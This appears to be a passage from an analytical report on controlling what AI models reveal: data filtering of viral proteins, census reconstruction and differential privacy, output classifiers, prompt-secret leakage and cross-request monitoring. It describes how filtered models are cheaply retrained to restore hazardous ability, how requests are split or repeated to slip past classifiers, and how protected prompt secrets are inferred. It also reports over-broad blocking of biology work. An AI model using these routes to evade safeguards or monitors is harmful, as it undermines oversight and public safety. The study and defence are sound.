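For example, suppose an unfiltered model gains 10 points on some test with each tenfold increase in size, a filtered one gains 3.6, and both become dangerous after gaining 30. The unfiltered model reaches that point after three tenfold increases and the filtered one after more than eight. With these invented numbers, the filter delays the danger for a very long time but does not remove it. Nobody can do this calculation for real viruses yet because no benchmark converts scores like those of Maiwald and colleagues into biological risk, as they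 point out.

### Differences between virus families

The average also hides large differences. The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the score of the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Virus family | Sets of measurements | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses, such as HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviruses, such as dengue | 3 | −0.294 |
| Influenza viruses and their relatives | 9 | −0.018 |
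| Siphoviruses, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral proteins tested | 31 | −0.124 |

The six sets of retrovirus measurements account for just over half of the total loss. Retroviruses are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter had any effect on this test. The drop for flaviviruses is nearly as large, but it comes from only three sets.

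A small drop could mean that other proteins substitute well for the deleted ones, or that the unfiltered model already did poorly on the family. The second explanation probably matters more here. ESM-2 does relatively poorly on viruses, and when Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models predicted hidden letters, filtering tended to reduce performance most on the families that the unfiltered model predicted best. A model that is better at influenza might therefore lose more from the same filter. Until someone tests that, we can't assume the 36% applies to every virus.

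Knowledge of one virus family did not transfer much to another. When the researchers removed only some families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse at those and stayed about as good at the rest. Narrow filters were also efficient. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but did only 1.6 times as much damage to predictions of viral proteins. A developer worried about a few families could therefore delete those without affecting most virus research.

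Filtering may work especially well for proteins. Much of a viral protein's sequence is the arbitrary result of evolutionary accidents, which makes it hard to infer from other data. A written method may be easier to reconstruct. The studies of medicine, cybersecurity and nuclear physics found the same trend with size, but they mostly measured how well models predict text, not whether they can derive a method.

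### Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers of biological models already use such filters. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and those of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting viral mutations and hardly changed its performance on other proteins.

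Evo 2 also did badly on human viruses at first. But Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that it still contained information about the effects of viral mutations that did not show up in its ordinary predictions. Using this information, they predicted the effects about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. A developer who tests only a filtered model's normal output may therefore underestimate what the model has learned.

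That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the unfiltered model was a version of ESM-2, which is poor at viruses, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations were modest. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so it's unclear how much knowledge the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues compared matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, and one of their tests also used the models' internal workings to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. In that test, filtering lowered the largest model's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, so it made a small difference inside the model too.

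### The cost of restoring what the filter removed

Filtering a model's training data doesn't prevent others from training the model on the removed data later. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and train it further. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the deleted viral proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took at most $79 of computing, less than half a percent of the computing used to train it originally. This training slightly reduced the model's ability on other proteins.

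The cost rose with model size, from less than 15 cents for the smallest models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer examples because they learn faster. They do learn faster, but filtering also sets them back more, and that effect was stronger. The cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models, though no one has tested any.

O'Brien and colleagues found that language models trained on filtered data resisted about ten times as much retraining as models with other safeguards. They tested retraining on up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this filtering would still cost less than $100 in computing.

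The deleted data may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that their threat-related papers came with a test set that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous data would probably take even more expertise to collect. Viral protein data is easier to get, because most of the sequences are in public databases. The auxiliary information in the earlier condition then includes everything the developer deleted, and the filter protects only against people who don't use that information. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data. Their results support this, since their models needed data from a virus family to perform well on that family.

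In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a way to make it harder for a model to relearn filtered knowledge. They trained a model on text without medical documents, and periodically adjusted it during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The new method multiplied that amount by 3 at 113 million parameters and by 20 at about one billion. Performance on biology fell somewhat, and general ability fell very little.

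The largest model still needed only 2.09 million tokens to recover, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Training on 2.09 million tokens would cost about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed. These figures understate the protection, because the model's answers to medical questions recovered more slowly than its text prediction. But even if a twentyfold increase applied to the largest protein model, restoring its lost ability would cost less than $1,600, which might deter a curious amateur but not a determined group.

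### The same tools in a censor's hands

A filter that can remove papers on pathogens can also remove accounts of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who develop filtering and other ways of controlling models are unintentionally building tools for censorship. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information from training data and building lists of sensitive keywords. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values".

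Models can also pick up censorship that their developers never intended. Ball and Hackemann describe studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese. The Chinese government influences much of the text available in that script, so models trained on it learn to leave out the same information.

One advantage of filtering for a censor is that it's harder to notice than a refusal. If a chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, users can tell that the subject is forbidden, but a chatbot trained on data that never mentions them might just give a vague or false answer. However, Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that filtering is the hardest of these methods to misuse, since it requires control over the whole training process and enough money to run it.

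It's less clear how much safety research adds to what censors can already do. They have used keyword lists for years, but classifiers that take little compute are a more useful addition because they can detect a viewpoint as well as a name. Token filtering could also remove one sentence from an otherwise useful history. But a famous event appears in far more documents than a laboratory technique does, so a filter would probably miss many documents about the event. A user could also paste in an article that the model had never seen.

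Ball and Hackemann ask for competition between models and better audits, not an end to alignment research. A developer that filters its training data could help by publishing the list of subjects it removes, so outsiders could check that the list covers hazardous subjects such as pathogens and not political ones. Publishing the removed documents would expose the knowledge that filtering is meant to withhold.

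### Models that reason and search the web

None of these experiments used a model that could reason at length. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and the protein models can't read text. The experiments measured what a model absorbs from permitted data during training. *Connecting the Dots* showed that this can include facts that no document states. But a frontier model can also reason its way to an answer when someone asks a question, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did.

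Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues likewise haven't checked whether their results hold at the scale of frontier models.

Web search is probably the more immediate problem. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered well when the prompt included a relevant abstract, so a filtered model that can search should be able to use what it finds. They argue that such a model would add little, because its user could run the same search. That is true of an expert, but a novice may be unable to tell which papers matter or how they fit together. A capable model could work that out, so the filter protects least where the web already contains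 all the necessary information.

Filtering might still help a company that runs the model on its own servers. Rathi and Radford point out that a model with no knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitoring systems more text in which to spot a dangerous request. This works only if the model writes its reasoning down and the company can read it. Someone who has downloaded the model can run it without monitoring.

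Outsiders can't judge how much protection filtering gives current frontier models, because developers publish few details. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering hazardous content, but none said precisely what it had removed or how it had measured the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and defers filters for individual harms to future training runs.

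Roland and colleagues' modules could reduce the training needed to test whether a frontier model can infer a deleted subject, because a single training run produces versions of the model with and without that subject.

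## The 2020 US census: adding noise to published results

The US Census Bureau can't leave people out of a census the way an AI developer can leave hazardous papers out of a model's training data. It has to collect everyone's answers, keep them confidential and publish counts that states use to draw voting districts, so it has to protect the answers by changing what it publishes. For the 2020 census, it added random noise to most of its counts, in amounts governed by differential privacy. This is the best-developed control on outputs, but in June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise from future releases.

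### Solving a block by hand

Counts and averages can reveal facts about individuals, even though they describe groups. Each one is an equation about the people counted, and enough equations have only one solution. If an agency reports that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35, either of them can work out the other's age.

Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, give a larger example, an invented block with seven residents. The agency withholds any row that describes only one or two people, such as the row for Black males, and publishes these:

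| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |
| Married | 4 | 51 | 54 |

Multiplying each mean by the number of people gives the sum of their ages, and the rest is arithmetic:

1. The four Black residents' ages add up to 194, and those of the three Black females to 110. The fourth Black resident is therefore an 84-year-old male, whose row the agency had withheld.
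2. The three males' ages add up to 132, which leaves 48 for the other two. Since the median is 30, one is 30 and the other is 18. Both are white.
3. The three white residents' ages add up to 72, so the third is a 24-year-old female.
4. One of the Black females is 36, the median, and the other two ages add up to 74. The median for all Black residents, 51, is halfway between 36 and the older of those two ages. She is therefore 66, and the youngest is 8.
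5. The six residents other than the child have ages that add up to 258, and the four married ones account for 216. The two single adults' ages must add up to 42, and only 18 and 24 do.

Withholding more rows adds only limited protection. Without the row for Black females, there are only two solutions. Without the rows for males and females, there are eight, but four of the seven residents appear in all eight. Real blocks have more residents and more tables, but a program can do the algebra. A free program solved this block in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop.

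### How inaccurate the answers have to be

Small errors in the published figures don't necessarily prevent reconstruction. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors have to be. Suppose each of n people has a secret bit bᵢ, which is 1 if they have some illness and 0 if they don't. An observer asks how many people in a group Q have the illness, and gets an answer a(Q) that is wrong by at most αn:

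|a(Q) − Σ bᵢ| ≤ αn, where the sum runs over the people in Q

If the observer asks about all 2ⁿ possible groups and each answer is off by at most αn, any list of bits that fits the answers to within that error is right for all but at most 4αn people. With errors of up to 5% of n, the list is right for at least 80% of people.

Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that no list that fits every answer is wrong about more than 4αn people. Suppose one were. Then it would be wrong in the same direction for more than 2αn of them, for example by giving them a 0 when the truth is 1. If we count exactly those people, the true count and the list's count would differ by more than 2αn. But both counts are within αn of the published answer, so they can differ by at most 2αn.

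Asking 2ⁿ questions is impossible even for a dataset of a hundred people. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only O(n) random questions (a number proportional to n) and recovers all but O(α²n²) of the bits. It works when errors are well below √n. In a dataset of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so answers accurate to within a few people would let an attacker recover most of the bits.

Both results hold whatever causes the errors, so they also apply to rounding. Errors large enough to prevent reconstruction may still leave some people unprotected. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agency that calculates all its statistics from a random half of its records. Nobody could reconstruct three-quarters of the secrets from these statistics, but they might still reveal everything about the half that the agency used.

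### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, or nearly 500 for each of the 309 million people counted. Many described a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau reports on, and some blocks had only one resident. To protect people's privacy, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere before publishing, but otherwise it relied on aggregating the data into tables.

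Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), who were employees and contractors of the Bureau, tested that protection in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used a program to find a set of records, with each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, that fitted 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Even without the program, three tables showed that the only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29.

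For 70% of inhabited blocks, the program could prove that only one set of records fitted when ages were sorted into 38 bands. These blocks tend to be small, so they contained only 97 million people, just under a third of the population. Across the country, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched a real census response when ages were in bands, and 46.6% matched when ages had to be exact.

The reconstructed records had no names. To add them, Abowd and colleagues linked the records to two lists of people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. One list combined files from four commercial data companies. The other came from the census responses, to simulate an attacker with excellent information. Each link gave a named person a race and ethnicity, which the team checked against that person's census response.

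| | Commercial list | List from census responses |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Share linked to a reconstructed record | 57.9% | 97.0% |
| Share linked and confirmed as correct | 23.9% | 75.5% |
| Precision (share of links that were correct) | 41.2% | 77.9% |

### Whether the attack beat guessing

The Bureau had published earlier versions of these results, and critics were unconvinced. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. Neighbours often share a race and ethnicity, so someone can often guess a resident's correctly from the make-up of the block, without reconstructing anything.

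For the population as a whole, Abowd and colleagues' own figures support this objection. With the commercial list, assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block was right for 45.9% of links, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction. With the better list, the reconstruction was right more often, but by only 1.3 percentage points.

Abowd and colleagues replied that the people at risk are those who differ from their neighbours. They looked at residents of blocks with only one solution who were the only person in their block of their sex and age band and did not share its most common race and ethnicity. The reconstruction linked 2.4 million of these roughly 3.4 million people, and 95% of those links were correct. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right 20%.

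This is a good answer to Ruggles and Van Riper, because the tables could reveal these people's answers only if the tables included them. But an outsider would probably do worse than 95%. The team used the confidential responses to identify the people who differed from their neighbours, while an attacker would see only the reconstructed records. With the commercial list, the team also limited this comparison to people whom the list placed on the right block, which was only about 106 million of its 287 million entries. An attacker wouldn't know which entries those were.

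Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much the reconstructions could differ, since their number matters little if they are nearly all alike. When ages were grouped into bands, at most 20.1% of the records in any reconstruction could differ from the file used to produce the tables, and in 70% of blocks no records could differ.

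Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity, which may seem like minor secrets, as an illustration. They warn that a similar attack might reveal that a child is adopted or that a household has more people than its lease allows. They did not try to reconstruct these facts, so it is less certain how exposed they were.

### One noisy count

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much any one record can affect what an agency publishes. Let M be a randomised method of producing results, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results T,

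P(M(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ T)

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If it is zero, the results can't depend on anyone's record, so they are useless. A larger ε allows more accurate results and reveals more about individuals. If an observer already knows every record but one, the results can change their odds on what that record contains by a factor of at most e^ε.

Suppose seven people on a block are over 65. An observer knows about six of them and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular neighbour is the seventh. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the agency can use the Laplace mechanism, which adds to the count a random number y with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|y|). With ε = 0.5, the average absolute value of y is 2.

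Suppose the noise is +0.9 and the agency publishes 7.9. If the true count were 6, the noise would have had to be +1.9, which is less likely than +0.9 by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The observer's confidence that the neighbour is over 65 therefore rises from 50% to 62%. No published number could raise it above 62% or lower it below 38%.

The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the count, not on how many people are counted, so an error of 2 matters a great deal on a block with seven older residents and hardly at all in a county with 50,000.

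### How losses add up

A second table with fresh noise gives the observer more information, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the agency published ten counts that each depended on the same neighbour, with ε = 0.5 for each, the total ε could reach 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the observer's confidence could then rise from 50% to more than 99%.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) explains that several independent analyses of the same people's data remain differentially private when combined if each one is private on its own. This property, called composition, lets an agency choose a total ε and divide it among its tables. Swapping has no comparable way of adding up risk, which is partly why the Bureau was surprised by what its 2010 tables revealed together.

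Adding the ε values of all the releases gives the worst-case total. The agency can prove a lower total if it accepts a very small probability, δ, that the limit fails. For 100 releases with ε = 0.1 each, addition gives 10. A standard formula for k releases, ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1), gives about 6.3 when δ is one in a million.

### The 2020 budget and its cost

In June 2021 the Bureau set a budget of ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, of which 17.14 was for tables about people and 2.47 for tables about housing. It set δ at one in ten billion, and used a further part of its budget for later tables.

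The formal guarantee is very weak. It allows an observer's odds about someone's answers to change by a factor of up to e^17.14, or about 28 million, which is enough to go from even odds to near certainty. But this is only an upper limit, for an ideal attacker who uses every table perfectly.

To measure what a realistic attacker could do, Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 responses and repeated their attack. They then tried two levels of swapping. The table shows the results for the 3.4 million people who stood out from their neighbours, when the attack used the list from census responses.

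| Method | Precision | People whose race and ethnicity it got right |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the tables published in 2010 | 95.2% | 2,301,000 |
| Attack after swapping 5% of households | 97.4% | 3,111,000 |
| Attack after swapping 50% of households | 77.9% | 1,568,000 |
| Attack on the 2020 system's output | 21.8% | 147,000 |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's make-up | 20.2% | 488,000 |

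Against the 2020 system, the attack was hardly more precise than guessing, though a better attack might succeed. The mathematical guarantee covers every attack, but with such a large ε it rules out very little. The case for the Bureau's settings therefore depends more on the experiment than on the guarantee.

The noise reduced accuracy most in small places. The Bureau left each state's total population exact. In areas with at least 500 people, it aimed to get the largest racial or ethnic group's share right to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time. Single blocks were much less reliable, and the published data implausibly show some where only children live. The Bureau advises people to combine blocks so that the errors partly cancel.

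The test on 2010 data shows the same pattern. When ages were grouped into bands, 36.7% of the records that the 2020 system produced matched a real response, compared with 96.4% after the swapping used in 2010. The 2020 system's match rate was 8% on blocks with fewer than ten people and 77% on blocks with at least 1,000. Some loss of accuracy on small blocks is unavoidable, because an accurate table about a three-person block would reveal information about those three people.

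### Alabama's lawsuit and the ban on noise

Alabama sued in March 2021, before the Bureau had released the redistricting data. The state argued that the law entitled it to accurate counts, and that deliberately altered counts would distort its voting districts. The Bureau replied that the law also required it to keep responses confidential. In June a three-judge federal panel refused to stop the release, partly because the final data did not exist yet and any harm was speculative. Alabama dropped the case in September, so no court decided whether the method was lawful.

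Political opposition continued into 2026. That April, Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, wrote that the government had taken real communities and "replaced them with statistical fiction", according to Columbia Gorge News. The Bureau announced the method in December 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, though critics have blamed the Biden administration for it.

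On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to any new statistical product. The order makes coarsening the preferred method, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or using wider age groups. It allows the Bureau to withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, but not products already published. The Bureau plans to publish a demonstration of its new approach in mid-2027, before a 2028 rehearsal for the 2030 census.

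An advantage of coarsening is that coarse counts are still true, so users don't have to allow for random errors. But this also means an attacker can use them as reliable equations. Even a count rounded to the nearest ten gives a range that a reconstruction program can use. Protection then depends on publishing few enough figures, and the Bureau has no equivalent of ε for deciding when to stop.

Abowd and colleagues tested a version of the Bureau's 1980 rules for withholding figures. This version would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables and still would not have provably protected people with unique records. States need those tables to draw districts with equal populations. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau back towards its 1980 standards.

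Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that Bureau leaders told statisticians in August 2026 that they were not discontinuing any data products. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded the ban would make some data impossible to publish. Both can be true if the Bureau keeps its data products but publishes them in less detail.

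The government could also undo protection that people already have, because the noise in the 2020 tables would no longer protect anyone if the Bureau published exact versions. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes a 2025 strategy document by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, about republishing "corrected" 2020 results without differential privacy.

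### Inferences that don't depend on one person's record

Even a small ε leaves many inferences possible. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white alone. Anyone who knows that a woman lives there can infer with 96.7% confidence that she is white, whether or not she answered the census. Abowd and colleagues don't count this as a breach of confidentiality, because her own record made almost no difference to the inference.

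This distinction was behind another dispute about the 2020 system. Christopher Kenny and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could still predict voters' race accurately from names, addresses and the noisy census data. Abowd and colleagues say this isn't a failure of the system, because the predictions rely on general patterns that a census is supposed to reveal. They are right about what differential privacy promises, but such predictions can still reveal a person's race when that person wanted to keep it private.

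The earlier condition for a successful deletion compared an observer who has the released data with one who doesn't. Differential privacy instead compares a release that includes one person's record with a release that leaves it out. A release can therefore make someone's height, income or illness much easier to guess without violating the guarantee, as in Dwork and Naor's example of Terry Gross's height.

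Differential privacy's guarantee covers individual people's records, so it doesn't protect hazardous knowledge such as a way of making a weapon. If 500 papers describe the method, removing any one of them makes little difference to what a reader can learn from the rest, and a differentially private summary of the collection may describe the method accurately.

### Training language models with noise

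Developers can also use differential privacy to train language models. The usual method calculates how each training example would change the model, limits the size of that change, and adds noise to the combined changes at every step. The privacy losses from all the steps add up to a total ε for the finished model. Answering questions afterwards doesn't increase ε, as long as the answers draw on the training data only through the model.

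Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, which is a much stronger guarantee than the census's. The guarantee also makes the model much less capable, and Google found it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

The guarantee's protection depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If a private fact appears in only one sequence, the model should reveal almost nothing about it. But if someone's posts fill 50 sequences, the simple bound for all of them is 50 × 2 = 100, and a limit of e¹⁰⁰ on the change in odds is too large to matter in practice. A developer could treat everything a person wrote as one record, but this would require more noise and knowledge of which accounts belong to the same person,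 which many users of pseudonyms try to hide.

The guarantee also doesn't cover data a model receives after training. A user can paste in a stranger's comments or let the model search websites whose owners added no noise. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built could have inferred a volunteer's address from his e-mail domain even if its model had been trained with an ε of zero on everything he had written. The Bureau can divide a privacy budget among its tables because it holds the responses and decides what to publish from them. Nobody has that control over every source a chatbot might use to answer an open question, so its developer also needs other controls, such as filters on its answers.

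## Output checks and restricted access for general-purpose models

If a model can already infer a protected fact, either from its training or from a user's prompt, the developer can train it to refuse, check its answers, monitor how each customer uses it, or restrict who may use it. Companies usually combine these controls because each one misses something that another might catch.

### Refusals and classifiers

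Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Its refusals are based only on the conversation, so it can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. The conversation may also show only part of the task, which is probably why privacy instructions blocked so little in some of the re-identification tests.

A developer can also run a classifier, like those that filter training data, on users' requests or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one. Anthropic had found that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This rerouting caused a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's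 *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology requests it had been rerouting were safe for Fable 5 to answer. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so biologists still couldn't use the model for professional research. Harmful and useful work overlap heavily in these fields. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

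When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags are harmless. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch about ten harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. With so many false flags, rerouting a request to a weaker model makes more sense than banning the person who sent it.

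### One answer at a time

A classifier that checks one answer at a time, like a filter that checks one document at a time, can miss what several of them reveal together. No single training example revealed that City 50337 was Paris, but the examples together did. Similarly, people can split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless.

In the earlier condition, the observer's auxiliary information K includes every answer they have already received, from this model or any other. An output check should therefore test what the next answer would reveal to someone who has all those answers. A classifier that is given only the next answer can't do this, however accurate it is.

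### Secrets that show through harmless answers

A single answer can also reveal a secret that it never mentions. The evidence comes from secrets in a model's prompt, where a business might put a customer's medical history or its own confidential plans. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

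| Model | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

None of the stories contained the secret word, so a filter that searched for it would have let them all through. But when the word was "violin", Sonnet wrote about a slender stringed instrument and its bow. In a separate test that allowed up to 20 guesses, Opus guessed the exact word for 14 of 30 stories it had written.

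The stronger instruction in the last column did not make the stories neutral. When Opus had to avoid everything associated with "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and then drives dangerously fast. A score far below 50% is as informative as one equally far above it, because a reader who knows which instruction the model received can reverse the guesses. GPT-5.4's 41.9% gives only about 0.02 bits of information per guess, but its 8.8% gives 0.57 bits. The stronger instruction did make the exact word much harder to guess, with exact guesses across the seven models falling from 45 out of 210 to 2.

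Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret words. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so its answer hardly depended on the secret. This nearly meets the earlier condition, but an assistant that gives everyone the same answer is not very useful.

Leakage increased with model size. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while readers of stories by a 70-billion-parameter version were right 84% of the time. Better readers also extracted more, as we would expect from Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information. Opus matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories to the right word, while DeepSeek itself matched 78%.

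Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found a similar leak with numbers. They gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then collected the models' answers to ordinary, unrelated requests and trained a small model to infer the number from them. Using answers to the most revealing requests, it recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus, where a blind guess is right once in 10,000 times. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did not leak detectably when the number had four or more digits.

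Here too, the effort to hide the secret seems to cause much of the leak. Models tended to avoid the protected number, and those that avoided it most also leaked most. A long confidentiality policy made Opus leak far more than a one-line instruction did. The attack requires that the attacker know how long the number is and that the prompt name it as confidential.

Fairoze and colleagues also tested how much an ordinary check misses. They tried to infer 15 facts about users, such as health conditions and financial events, from Opus's routine answers. The ordinary check, a language model that judged only what the text stated or implied, detected 8% of the true facts and wrongly reported 2% of the false ones. The trained attacker detected 64% but wrongly reported 32%. At the same false alarm rate as the ordinary check, it detected 14%. The check therefore misses most of the facts that can be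 inferred, but an attacker who needs to be nearly certain about one person would detect only a little more than the check does.

An input limit is the more dependable safeguard for this kind of secret. A model answering an unrelated question can't leak a medical record that isn't in its prompt.

### Monitoring many requests

In the lawsuit over its readiness ratings, the Army argued that it would have noticed people asking for one unit's rating at a time. AI developers now look for such patterns by analysing many requests together. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, checking each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts.

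The developer also uses aggregation, to infer a customer's purpose from requests that individually reveal little. Suppose one customer in 100,000 wants to build a weapon, and such a customer is twice as likely as an ordinary biologist to send each request the developer sees. The probability that the customer is dangerous is about 1 in 50,000 after one request, 1% after ten and 91% after 20. This calculation assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is often false. A virologist may send similar requests for months, and the twentieth may reveal nothing about their purpose that the first did not.

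Monitoring finds misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including suspected state espionage, extortion and the surveillance of dissidents. Five cases involved biology. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users in these cases got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

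These figures don't measure how much misuse the company missed. Only one published case involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. It was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The two models' stricter safeguards may have worked, or people who got past them may have been harder to detect.

Limits on volume require less judgment. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions users who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 500 attempts has a 39% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 2% for someone limited to 20. But a limit on each account does little to stop a person with 50 accounts, and it hinders a security team checking a large program for flaws.

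Developers also have no principled way to decide how many answers to allow, because a chatbot's ordinary answers have no equivalent of the Census Bureau's privacy budget.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

Finding patterns across requests requires keeping what users wrote. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing (known as zero data retention). Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers may open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

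Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to accept Anthropic's requirement to keep data logs. Some must follow rules that don't allow an AI company's reviewers to see legal documents or drug-safety reports. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's policy with a system that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes that system, in which automated programs examine related requests together. The records stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

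Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but its alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This should work well for a bank whose login details have been stolen. It seems less suitable when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer then receives the alerts about its own misuse.

Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends this to some vetted cybersecurity customers, who get a model with fewer restrictions. For now, Anthropic can't compare these customers' requests over time, the kind of monitoring it had called necessary.

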